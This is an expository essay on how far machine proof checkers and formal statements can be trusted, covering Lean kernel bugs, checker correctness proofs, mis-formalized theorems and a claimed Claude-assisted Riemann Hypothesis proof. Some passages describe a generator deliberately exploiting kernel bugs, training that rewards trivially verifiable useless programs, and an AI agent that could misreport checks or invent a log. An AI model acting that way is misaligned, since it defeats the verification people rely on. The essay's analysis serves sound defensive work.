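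Even unrelated bugs give less protection than one might expect. Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one invalid attempt in a million, and their errors are independent. A generator that only stumbles on errors would get past both about once in a trillion attempts. But a generator that looks for bugs can study each kernel separately and then write one proof that exploits both, as in the Collatz case. If it takes a thousand hours to find a bug in each kernel, it takes about two thousand to find both, plus however long it takes to combine them. A second kernel multiplies the difficulty of fooling the system by accident, but it may only double the difficulty of fooling it on purpose. (Some pairs of bugs will not fit together in one proof, which makes the attacker's job harder.)

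In February Breitner (2026) counted five kernels in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, and considered three of them serious and complete. By late November there were 36, including some written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. The arena tests each kernel on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one invalid proof. The current official kernel judged all 247 proofs correctly.

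A perfect score shows mainly that a checker avoids errors somebody has already thought of, because anyone can download most of the tests and adjust a checker until it passes. The arena assigns no correct answer to thirty corner cases, and the checkers often give different results on them. For nanoda, the arena records every kind of failure as a rejection. This does not harm soundness, because a false proof that crashes the checker has still not passed.

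The 36 are also not independent of one another. Several are variants of the same program, and nanobruijn is a modified nanoda. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*, Claude wrote all the modifications. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that an AI system must never write the checker would forbid this. Nanobruijn accepted none of the invalid proofs. An AI agent also wrote all of vow-lean-kernel, which accepted two of the invalid proofs, although the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts".

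### Checkers with correctness proofs

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody has tried, whereas a proof about the checker could cover all of them. In a discussion involving Carneiro, Song and colleagues (2023), Carneiro identified two theorems that would together establish that Lean is sound:

1. Everything the kernel accepts is a theorem of Lean's type theory, meaning the logic as people have written it down, independently of any program.
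2. That type theory has a model in set theory. In other words, we can interpret its types as sets so that every theorem comes out true, which means that False is not a theorem.

The second requires slightly more than ordinary set theory. It assumes an infinite series of "universes", which are sets so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. Even so, Carneiro was more worried about the first, because "In a big program there is a lot of room for trivial errors". The events of 2026 justified his concern. De Moura classed the Collatz bug as an implementation error, not a flaw in the underlying theory, and the August bugs also look like programming errors.

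Lean4Lean is partly an attempt to prove the first theorem. The program is a complete checker that can process all of Mathlib, and *Lean4Lean* reports that it took 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel in tests. The paper's correctness proof covers only parts of the kernel. According to the project's page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, one file contains conjectures about the typing rules, so any result that uses them is conditional. Lean4Lean shared the Collatz bug, so the proof evidently did not cover the code for new types. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* lists no invalid proofs that the current version accepts and seven valid ones that it rejects.

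*Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* presents a checker with a proof that it accepts exactly what a formal specification of Coq's logic allows. The checker is therefore sound and complete, but only relative to that specification, and it leaves out three features of Coq, including modules. The proof also has to assume that every computation in Coq's logic eventually stops, which nobody can prove within Coq.

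Two newer Lean checkers, con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust), also have correctness proofs. In the arena, neither accepted an invalid proof or rejected a valid one, but both declined to judge three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones. Declining is safe, because the user can treat it as a rejection. Con-ron checks Mathlib in less than ten minutes of processor time, con-leche in 17 and the official kernel in 34, so a checker with a correctness proof need not be slow. The two also agree on corner cases where the other checkers disagree, but they probably share a design, in which case their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

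The value of a correctness proof depends on how much of the software it covers. A proof about a Rust program requires a formal description of what Rust code does, and both that description and the Rust compiler become part of the trusted base. A proof about the source code of Lean4Lean or con-leche would not have ruled out the August memory bug, which was in the Lean runtime that both programs run on.

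### Who checks the checker's proof?

A sceptic may feel that all this only moves the problem. The argument goes:

1. We want to know that a checker is sound, so we ask for a proof.
2. The proof is long, so we need a second checker to confirm it.
3. The second checker may have bugs, so we need a proof that it is sound too.
4. This never ends, so we never have a good reason to trust any checker.

Part of this objection cannot be answered. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so Lean cannot prove Carneiro's second theorem without assuming something stronger than Lean. But Gödel's result does not prevent a proof of the first theorem, which is only that a program follows certain rules, whether or not those rules are good. That proof would rule out bugs like the one in the Collatz case.

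Someone still has to write the rules down separately from the program. In a discussion about verifying a Lean kernel, Jason Rute (2021) joked that the proof becomes trivial if we define Lean's logic as whatever the kernel does. His point, which De Millo and colleagues had made earlier, was that a proof is useful only if the specification is independent of the code. A list of typing rules is easier to review than a fast kernel, which has many shortcuts. People have to review the rules, and no further proof can replace that review.

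As for the third step, a bug in the second checker does harm only if the correctness proof happens to trigger it. The August bugs needed deliberately constructed input, so an honest mistake in a correctness proof would be unlikely to trigger one. This argument is weaker if an AI system wrote the correctness proof, because the proof is then untrusted input like anything else the system produces. But each version of a checker has only one such proof, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than the thousands of proofs that the checker will later process. They can run it through many kernels and rerun it whenever a kernel is repaired. The arena already includes a large test file named con-leche, which the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche itself all accept. If the file contains con-leche's correctness proof, as the name suggests, then kernels by several programmers have confirmed that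 proof.

The final checker can also be very small. Carneiro's doctoral work included Metamath Zero, a minimal proof language that can verify the machine code of its own proof checker, according to POPL's *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026). Verifying machine code removes the need to trust the compiler, but not the hardware or the description of what each processor instruction does. Doubts about these would apply equally to every other use of the computer.

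The regress matters least to people who can wait for later checks. Mathematicians can keep an exported proof and recheck it after each repair to the checker, so a later check may reject a false theorem that an earlier one accepted. Tegmark and Omohundro, however, want computers to run a program as soon as a checker has accepted its proof. If a soundness bug lets a harmful program through, rechecking the proof will reveal the mistake only after the program has run.

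## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even a bug-free checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Kevin Buzzard gives a short example in Lean on his blog Xena. It defines the statement that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The definition compiles even though the statement is false.

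Nobody can prove this version, so a failed proof attempt would probably reveal the mistake. Errors that make a statement too easy to prove are worse. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, gives a bad Lean version of the fact that every prime above 2 is odd. The bad version assumes that p is prime and that p = 4. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is vacuous (true only because it applies to nothing), and Lean accepts a one-line proof of it. The same assumptions would let us prove that p equals 7.

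### Four questions about AI-generated Lean code

In November 2026 Buzzard set out four questions to ask before believing that AI-generated Lean code proves a theorem. In the summary by Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, they are roughly:

1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

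Compiling the code answers the second question, Comparator can answer the third, and running several kernels helps with the fourth. But no conventional program can answer the first, because, as De Millo and colleagues argued, what people mean is not a formal object.

Compiling alone is weak evidence. Patel (2025) reports in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?* that 234 of Claude Opus 4.5's solutions to formal problems compiled, but only 203 passed SafeVerify, a tool similar to Comparator. Most failures came from native_decide, a command that accepts a compiled program's answer as an axiom. In the same discussion, Jason Rute warned that such tools sometimes reject a good proof because of a trivial difference in form.

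OpenAI's October release shows why a person must check whether the formal statement says what was meant. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them (13 per cent), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Software can confirm the corollary's proof without detecting that the conjecture is missing. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before it had finished some of the formalizations. Avigad and colleagues add that many of the papers differ from their Lean code in subtle or significant ways.

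### Why a statement can be hard to read

Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state in Lean, and anyone who knows Lean can read that line because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. Other statements involve objects that Mathlib, Lean's main library, does not yet define. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of new code just to state the conjecture.

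In Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to none of the infinite families. Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that these definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, which says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved.

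That argument works only for errors that make the theorem false. A faulty definition that let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove.

Familiar notation can have a different meaning in Lean. Lean's functions have to return something for every input, so Mathlib sets 1/0 equal to 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from algebra, a textbook statement that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The statement takes for granted that the matrices have inverses. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions without containing the identity, which makes the Lean version false. Three human reviewers graded the Lean version 10, 5 and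 2 out of 10 for faithfulness.

### How often people get statements wrong

The most careful effort so far is *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026), which contains Lean statements, written by hand, of the main theorems of 50 recent papers. The team spent ten months writing the statements and reviewing each one in depth. They then had two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, look for errors. The models found mistakes that expert review had missed in 11 of the 50 statements, which the team confirmed and fixed before release.

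The models also found that seven of the published papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false. One paper bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ but does not require ℓ to be at least 2. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails.

Older collections are less accurate. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports errors in about 40 per cent of the formal statements in miniF2F, a benchmark that had been used for years to compare provers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's public collection of research problems in Lean, classifies 291 wrong statements that contributors had fixed. At least 83 per cent of these were plain translation errors, where the original was accurate and explicit. Browning and colleagues report that the number of fixes had reached 511 by October 2026.

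A formal statement that is too weak can make a prover look better than it is, and a false one can make it look worse. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) tested two provers on 20 problems with mechanically proven defects. Neither prover solved any of the problems as originally stated, but with corrected statements one solved three and the other solved two.

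### How often machines get them wrong

Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from university textbooks and had AI systems translate them into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. People then audited samples of the verdicts. GPT-5.2 was the only model that judged translations from the last two systems in the table.

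| System | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected | Real errors among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 54 | 45 | 9 | 7 (AI review) |
| GPT-5.2 with compiler feedback | 203 | 127 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5.2 with feedback, search and draft translations | 198 | 131 | 67 | 54 (human review) |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 214 | 189 | 25 | 1 (AI review) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 218 | 189 | 29 | 3 (AI review) |

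Compiler feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but it also raised the number that compiled and failed the faithfulness test from 9 to 76. A model that keeps revising until the error messages stop may produce valid Lean that states something other than what was meant. Proposing, checking and repairing in a loop is safe for proofs because the statement stays fixed while the proof changes. When the model also writes the statement, the checker has no fixed statement to check against.

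*LeanSide* (2026) reports the same problem in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps, which most needed checking, but for only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In twelve cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system corrected it because the Lean version would not otherwise compile.

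The two newest models did far better, but there are reasons to be cautious about their low error counts. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. An automatic judge's rejections also become less reliable as translations improve. For example, a judge might wrongly reject 10 per cent of good translations and wrongly accept 10 per cent of bad ones. If 30 per cent of the translations are bad, 79 per cent of its rejections are correct, but if only 1 per cent are bad, that share falls to 8 per cent.

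More advanced material is harder to translate. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested models, most of them small or open, on material from 103 graduate textbooks. At best, a model translated 9.8 per cent of statements and 16.7 per cent of definitions correctly. On about 700 items that depend on the longest chains of earlier definitions, the best model got 2.6 per cent right. Most of the failures did not compile, so they could not be mistaken for correct translations. But an automatic judge rejected roughly half of the best systems' translations that did compile.

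### Specifications that a useless program can meet

For software, the formal statement is the specification, and it is easy to write one that is too weak. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has nothing out of order. We could add that every number in the input must appear in the output, and vice versa. That rules out the empty list, but a program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The specification also has to require that each number appear equally often in the input and the output.

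Formal security requirements are particularly prone to leaving out part of what was meant. Tegmark and Omohundro's example of a security requirement is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a computer that lets nobody in at all satisfies it.

A programmer who wanted a sorting program would not write one that always returns an empty list. But training that rewards accepted proofs favours programs that are easy to verify, and a useless program is often the easiest. One precaution is to write some deliberately useless programs and try to prove that they meet the specification. If a proof succeeds, the specification is too weak. This check depends on somebody thinking of the right useless programs.

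Weak specifications were a problem long before AI systems wrote proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite studies of industrial verification in which faulty specifications accounted for a substantial share of the problems during proof attempts. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, had to revise their specifications many times to match the behaviour they intended.

### Ways to catch a wrong statement

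The simplest precaution is to use definitions that many people have already read and used. Browning and colleagues relied on Mathlib wherever they could, because its community reviews every definition. But Mathlib covers only part of mathematics. Browning and colleagues rated the main theorems of 207 papers by how hard they would be to state in Lean, and formalized none of the 74 in the two hardest categories. AI systems could write the missing definitions quickly, but people would still have to review them.

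Another test is to prove facts that should follow from a definition. If someone defines "prime", Lean should be able to prove that 2 and 3 are prime and that 1 and 4 are not. More than a third of the statements in the Formal Conjectures collection are sanity checks or basic facts of this kind. They catch mistakes in the cases that people think to test. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that left a condition out of a definition. Early checks missed the mistake, which surfaced only when a later proof kept failing. Even then, the agent could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong, and a human expert can help at that point.

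Automated provers can do some of this work. DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof and other provers on the collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and the results mostly reveal wrong statements. A suspiciously easy proof can also be a sign that a statement is wrong. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved the collection's version of a problem posed by Paul Erdős. In the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, started by Nguyễn (2025), Buzzard asked for someone to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Ammanamanchi and colleagues say Aristotle had found a trivial proof of something weaker than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* agrees that the statement contained an unintended extra assumption, but says the proof did not use it.

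Two people can also formalize the same theorem separately and have Lean prove their versions equivalent. But in ordinary logic, any two proven theorems are equivalent. If we can prove both 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, we can prove that each implies the other without using the assumption. Zhang and colleagues therefore required the proof in each direction to use the statement it started from. They compared 183 pairs of accepted translations and proved 113 equivalent, including 67 pairs written in different ways. The search for proofs failed on the other 70, which does not show that they differ. Two equivalent versions can also misstate the theorem in the same way, especially if the same model wrote both.

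Translating the Lean statement back into prose lets people who don't know Lean read it. However, *FormalRx* (2026) notes that automatic tests of this kind often have low recall, meaning they miss many of the cases they should identify. A theorem's name may also influence the translator. Buzzard named his false statement FermatsLastTheorem, and a language model translating it could easily write out the famous theorem and overlook the zeros.

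*The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) found that changing the automatic testing method could shift the measured share of faithful translations by 25 percentage points or more. In *FaithSieve* (2026), two experts compared an automatic test of meaning with their own judgement on 135 statements. The test accepted 105 of the 115 faithful statements, but it also accepted 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones.

AI reviewers seem more useful for flagging possible errors than for approving statements. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for errors in problem statements, it caught 91 per cent of the known ones, but only 24 per cent of its flags were correct. Someone has to sort through the false alarms, which is tedious, but Browning and colleagues found eleven mistakes this way that their own review had missed.

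It also helps to settle the statement before anyone has a proof. When OpenAI formalized its Navier–Stokes solution, it used a statement already in the Formal Conjectures collection and changed only technical details such as notation. Nobody could then have adjusted the statement to suit the proof, a worry De Millo and colleagues had about software. Still, Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians are debating whether the proof answers the original question. The official problem offers four alternatives, and OpenAI proved the two that allow an external force on the fluid, so the proof can meet the official terms and still leave open what happens without such a force.

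### How far short statements help

Defenders of software checking can reply that a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so people can review it with much less effort. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people can read one line carefully and leave 13 million lines to the checker. For the classification of finite simple groups, reading 5,600 lines of definitions is still far less work than reading the whole proof.

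But if each of the 5,600 lines had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake that reviewers miss, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 43 per cent. The saving also depends on having a trusted library. Of the 50 theorems that Browning and colleagues formalized, 36 were in their easiest category, where Mathlib already has every definition. A software specification may have to fill volumes to avoid leaving out something important, as De Millo and colleagues pointed out.

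Sometimes people have not agreed on what the definition should be. In the blog post *Formalization of QFT?*, Peter Woit of Columbia University discusses a Lean proof that a simple model satisfies the axioms of a quantum field theory, the kind of theory physicists use to describe elementary particles. He objects that physicists have no accepted definition of a quantum field theory, and that the one in the Lean code does not fit the theories that describe fundamental physics. He does not dispute the proof itself, which was standard long before anyone put it into Lean.

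## The Riemann Hypothesis proof of November 2026 as a test

Mathematicians have agreed on what the Riemann Hypothesis says since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no ordinary paper. The code is far too long for a person to read.

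Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, points out that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are wrong. Sceptics had other reasons to be wary. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) notes that Anthropic had gone public that same week, and Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics surrounding the argument. If Tegmark and Omohundro are right about checking, neither fact should affect whether the proof is judged correct.

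### The hypothesis in Lean

The Riemann zeta function ζ takes a complex number s and returns another. Its zeros, the values of s for which ζ(s) = 0, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis is that every zero either is a negative even number or has real part 1/2.

Mathlib's definition takes two lines of code. For every complex number s, it requires the real part of s to be 1/2 if

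- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not equal to −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and
- s is not 1.

Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. These are zeros of ζ whose real part is not 1/2, so the statement would be false without that condition. ζ has no finite value at 1, so the third condition keeps the statement from depending on the placeholder that Mathlib returns there.

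Anyone who knows some Lean can check those conditions in a few minutes. The definition of ζ takes longer to check because it depends on a lot of other mathematics. The file that states Alpöge's five main theorems without proving them contains 51,692 declarations, mostly Mathlib definitions and lemmas that the statements depend on.

Another of the five theorems is the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. This is one form of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The proof does not extend to broader forms, which cover other functions.

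### The first day of checks

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept a public log of his checks. By 22:05 UTC on the day of the announcement, it included these results:

| Check | Result | Problem it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules (files) | No errors | Gaps or broken code |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Lean's three standard axioms only | A hidden assumption |
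| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte | An altered definition |
| Run every module through Lean's kernel again | All accepted | A theorem that the kernel never checked |
| Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted | A bug in Lean's kernel |
| Run con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted | A bug in Lean's kernel |
| Compare the five theorems with the trusted statements | All five match | A proof of something else |

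Sutherland compiled the code with Lean 4.33.1, the August release that fixed the three soundness bugs Daniel Selsam had reported. The exported proof is a single 61.6-gigabyte data file, or 7.7 gigabytes compressed.

Nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads, or about 37 thread-hours. A thread is one stream of computation, and a large server runs many at once. Con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, or about 3.5 thread-hours. At ordinary cloud prices, the two runs together would cost a few dollars.

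According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), Alpöge worked on the proof with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. Those 41 days are about 2,100 times as long as nanoda's run and 18,000 times as long as con-leche's.

This comparison uses elapsed times because Anthropic does not appear to have published how much computing the search used. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the announcement did not identify the version of Claude. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem used six billion tokens for 13 million lines. At that rate, writing 17 million lines would take very roughly eight billion tokens, not counting any mathematical dead ends. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives a reported cost of $15 million for OpenAI's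 work on Navier–Stokes, which ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel. The six weeks also exclude earlier failures, including an attempt Anthropic has described in which Claude did not settle the hypothesis but found a related result.

So checking the proof probably took thousands of times less computation than finding it, though nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the ratio. For the Pythagorean triples proof, by contrast, the verified check used more processor time than the search. That proof works through an enormous number of cases, whereas Alpöge's consists mostly of general arguments that cover infinitely many cases.

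The 40 thread-hours exclude compiling the source code, but a sceptic can skip that step by starting from the exported file.

### Runs that ended without a verdict

Lean4Lean at first stopped without accepting or rejecting five modules because their computations exceeded its default limit on the number of steps. Sutherland raised the limit, and Lean4Lean accepted all five.

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 could not check the proof because it uses a kind of type declaration they did not support. Both returned the code for "declined", not the code for an invalid proof. The con-leche run in the table used a newer version that supports this kind of declaration.

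Con-leche accepted the proof only after an update. If programmers kept extending a checker until it accepted a particular file, they could easily introduce a bug that made it accept that file even if the proof was invalid. Con-leche's correctness proof is some protection against this, and Sutherland ran the new version in its "verified" mode. Nanoda and Lean's own kernel also accepted the same declaration.

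Two other runs were slow. Lean's official kernel, which uses only one thread, was still checking the full export on 22 November, and the complete Comparator run was also still running, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). The official kernel had already accepted every module separately.

### Claude Code ran the checks

Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run his checks. Rubinstein (2026) used it too, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, to repeat those checks at the University of Waterloo. Anthropic also made the generator, so its own product was operating the checkers.

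This doesn't affect how nanoda checks a given file. But even if nanoda is sound, the agent could give it the wrong file, misread the result or, at worst, invent a log.

Sutherland published the exported proof along with its hash, a 64-digit fingerprint that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. ENTER.CO reports that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced the file byte for byte. Anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can download the file and repeat the check by running con-leche with a few typed commands, without help from an AI system. Claude Code's role therefore matters mainly to people who rely only on Sutherland's and Rubinstein's reports.

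### Certification after one day

On 21 November the people who maintain Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" in the proof and certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers Buzzard's four questions in turn:

1. The formal statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
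2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported file.
3. The code proves that statement. Community members wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
4. The proof does not appear to exploit a flaw in Lean. Several checkers accepted the exported data. The correctness proofs of con-leche and con-ron, which are relative to set theory, also address possible flaws in Lean's logic itself.

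The first answer is unusually strong because, as with Navier–Stokes, the formal statement was written before the proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that people have since used computers to verify some of the proof's consequences for the distribution of primes, which would be surprising if Mathlib had defined the wrong function. Few open problems have a short definition that experts reviewed before a proof existed. The Hodge conjecture would be a much harder test because stating it requires so much new code.

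Sutherland's log did not fully support the fourth answer. The communities listed Lean's official kernel and con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the export, but Sutherland's kernel run was unfinished and his copy of con-ron had declined the file. Other people may have completed those runs, and a shorter proof soon made the discrepancy unimportant.

For comparison, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a separate attempt by a human mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo. Masullo says his 940-page manuscript is far from ready. If he finishes it, referees will need far longer than a day to read it.

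### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released two shorter proofs of the same five theorems. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, less than half of one per cent of the original, and the more readable one has about 300,000. Alpöge had acknowledged that his code contained a lot of unnecessary material, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). (He also said that his widely repeated figure of 250,000 pages for a written version had been a joke.)

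Sernau's team could cut so aggressively because the statements stayed fixed. If a cut removed something essential, Lean would reject the result, so nobody had to understand the whole argument to catch the mistake.

Rubinstein reported on 26 November that six kernels had accepted the compact proof, including Lean's official kernel, nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron. The run took five hours. His cluster did not allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

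The shorter proof is also weak evidence against a hidden soundness bug. If the original had relied on a proof of False, an attempt to shorten it as much as possible might have left little more than that proof of False, instead of 76,000 lines.

### Understanding the argument

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the proof into three parts. In simplified form:

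1. Take certain weighted sums over the primes up to x, and subtract their expected size. Show that the result never rises much above √x for any x between Y and Y¹·⁵, and that there are arbitrarily large values of Y for which this holds.
2. If ζ had a zero with real part greater than 1/2, the sums would have to break that limit. Therefore there is no such zero.
3. Apart from the negative even numbers, the zeros are symmetrical about the line where the real part is 1/2. A zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, which part 2 rules out. All these zeros therefore lie on the line.

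The second and third parts use methods that number theorists know well. Naskręcki's guide includes separate Lean checks of both that assume the first part. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first part, which combines several advanced areas of number theory. A mathematician can therefore see why the limit in the first part would prove the hypothesis without understanding why the limit holds.

Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The 265-page version of 22 November reduces the crucial inequality to thirteen hypotheses and does not fully prove any of them. Root.cz describes two longer write-ups, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems did much of the work on both, and nobody had independently reviewed either in full. MeteoWeb reports that Olga Holtz of Berkeley released a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, on 2 December.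 It sets out the central idea and, given its length, presumably leaves most of the details to other sources.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written before the certification, objected that nobody could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. It added that no mathematician could confirm the proof "with full certainty". That standard is too high, because mathematicians can't be fully certain of long proofs written by people either. As for responsibility, the Lean and Mathlib communities have since put their reputations behind the claim that the proof is correct. But they did not claim to understand it, and the association was right on that point.

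Many mathematicians distinguished between whether the proof was correct and whether anyone understood it. ENTER.CO quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers says the computer is "way pickier than I am", but that he still has to work to understand the proof himself.

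On 29 November the company Axiom announced an extension of the method to a wider class of functions. An independent check found that its Lean code compiles but relies on three extra axioms, each meant to express a published theorem. Until someone confirms that the axioms match those theorems, the new result is conditional, however many kernels accept it. Alpöge's proof needed no such comparison because it assumes only Lean's standard axioms.

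### The Clay Institute's position

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the hypothesis. Under its rules, a solution must normally appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Lean code on a personal website does not obviously meet the first condition. If a journal published a full account in early 2027, the institute could not consider an award before early 2029.

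Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but expected the path to real understanding to be "long and difficult". He later told the BBC that the institute had made no decision about the prize and that its rules came from "a pre-AI era", as International Business Times reports.

HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that by early December the institute had moved the hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to its "active" ones. That summary is unreliable in places (it credits the proof to Michael Atiyah). Its headline says the institute has accepted the solution, but its text describes only the start of a review, which could include a panel of experts.

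## When an exact probability can come with a certificate

People could check Alpöge's proof without considering any other argument about the zeta function, but a posterior probability depends on every case that fits the data. It is the total weight of those cases in which the hypothesis holds, divided by the total weight of all of them.

### Counting solutions

A problem in NP is to decide whether there is a certificate that a checker would accept. The matching problem in the class #P (pronounced "sharp P") is to count such certificates. For a Boolean formula, this means counting the assignments that satisfy it. A problem in #P is #P-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in #P.

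Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. For example, if every clause in a formula has two entries, a program can quickly tell whether the formula has a solution, but nobody knows a fast way to count the solutions.

Computing a posterior is at least as hard as counting, as a short argument shows:

1. Take any formula with n variables and set each variable by tossing a fair coin. Then toss one extra coin.
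2. If the extra coin lands heads, an alarm sounds whenever the assignment satisfies the formula. If it lands tails, the alarm sounds only when all n variables are true.
3. If m assignments satisfy the formula, the alarm can sound in m ways with heads and one way with tails, all equally likely.
4. The posterior probability of heads, given the alarm, is therefore m/(m + 1). Anyone who can compute it can work out m.

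The seven-clause formula used earlier to illustrate SAT has two solutions, so the posterior would be 2/3. Restoring the eighth clause leaves no solutions, and the posterior falls to 0. So even checking whether a posterior is zero can require solving SAT. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Dan Roth later proved the stronger result that it is #P-complete. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) gives this as a reason to use counting programs for inference.

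A list of m different solutions proves that a formula has at least m. To prove that it has exactly m, the generator also has to rule out every other assignment. When m is 0, this is the same as refuting the formula, which may already take a very long proof.

### From a network to a weighted formula

Inference problems are often expressed as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain quantity, arrows show which quantities directly influence others, and each node has a table of probabilities. For example, a network might have two nodes, a pump and a warning light. The pump has a fault with probability 0.1. The light comes on with probability 0.9 if there is a fault and 0.2 if there is not.

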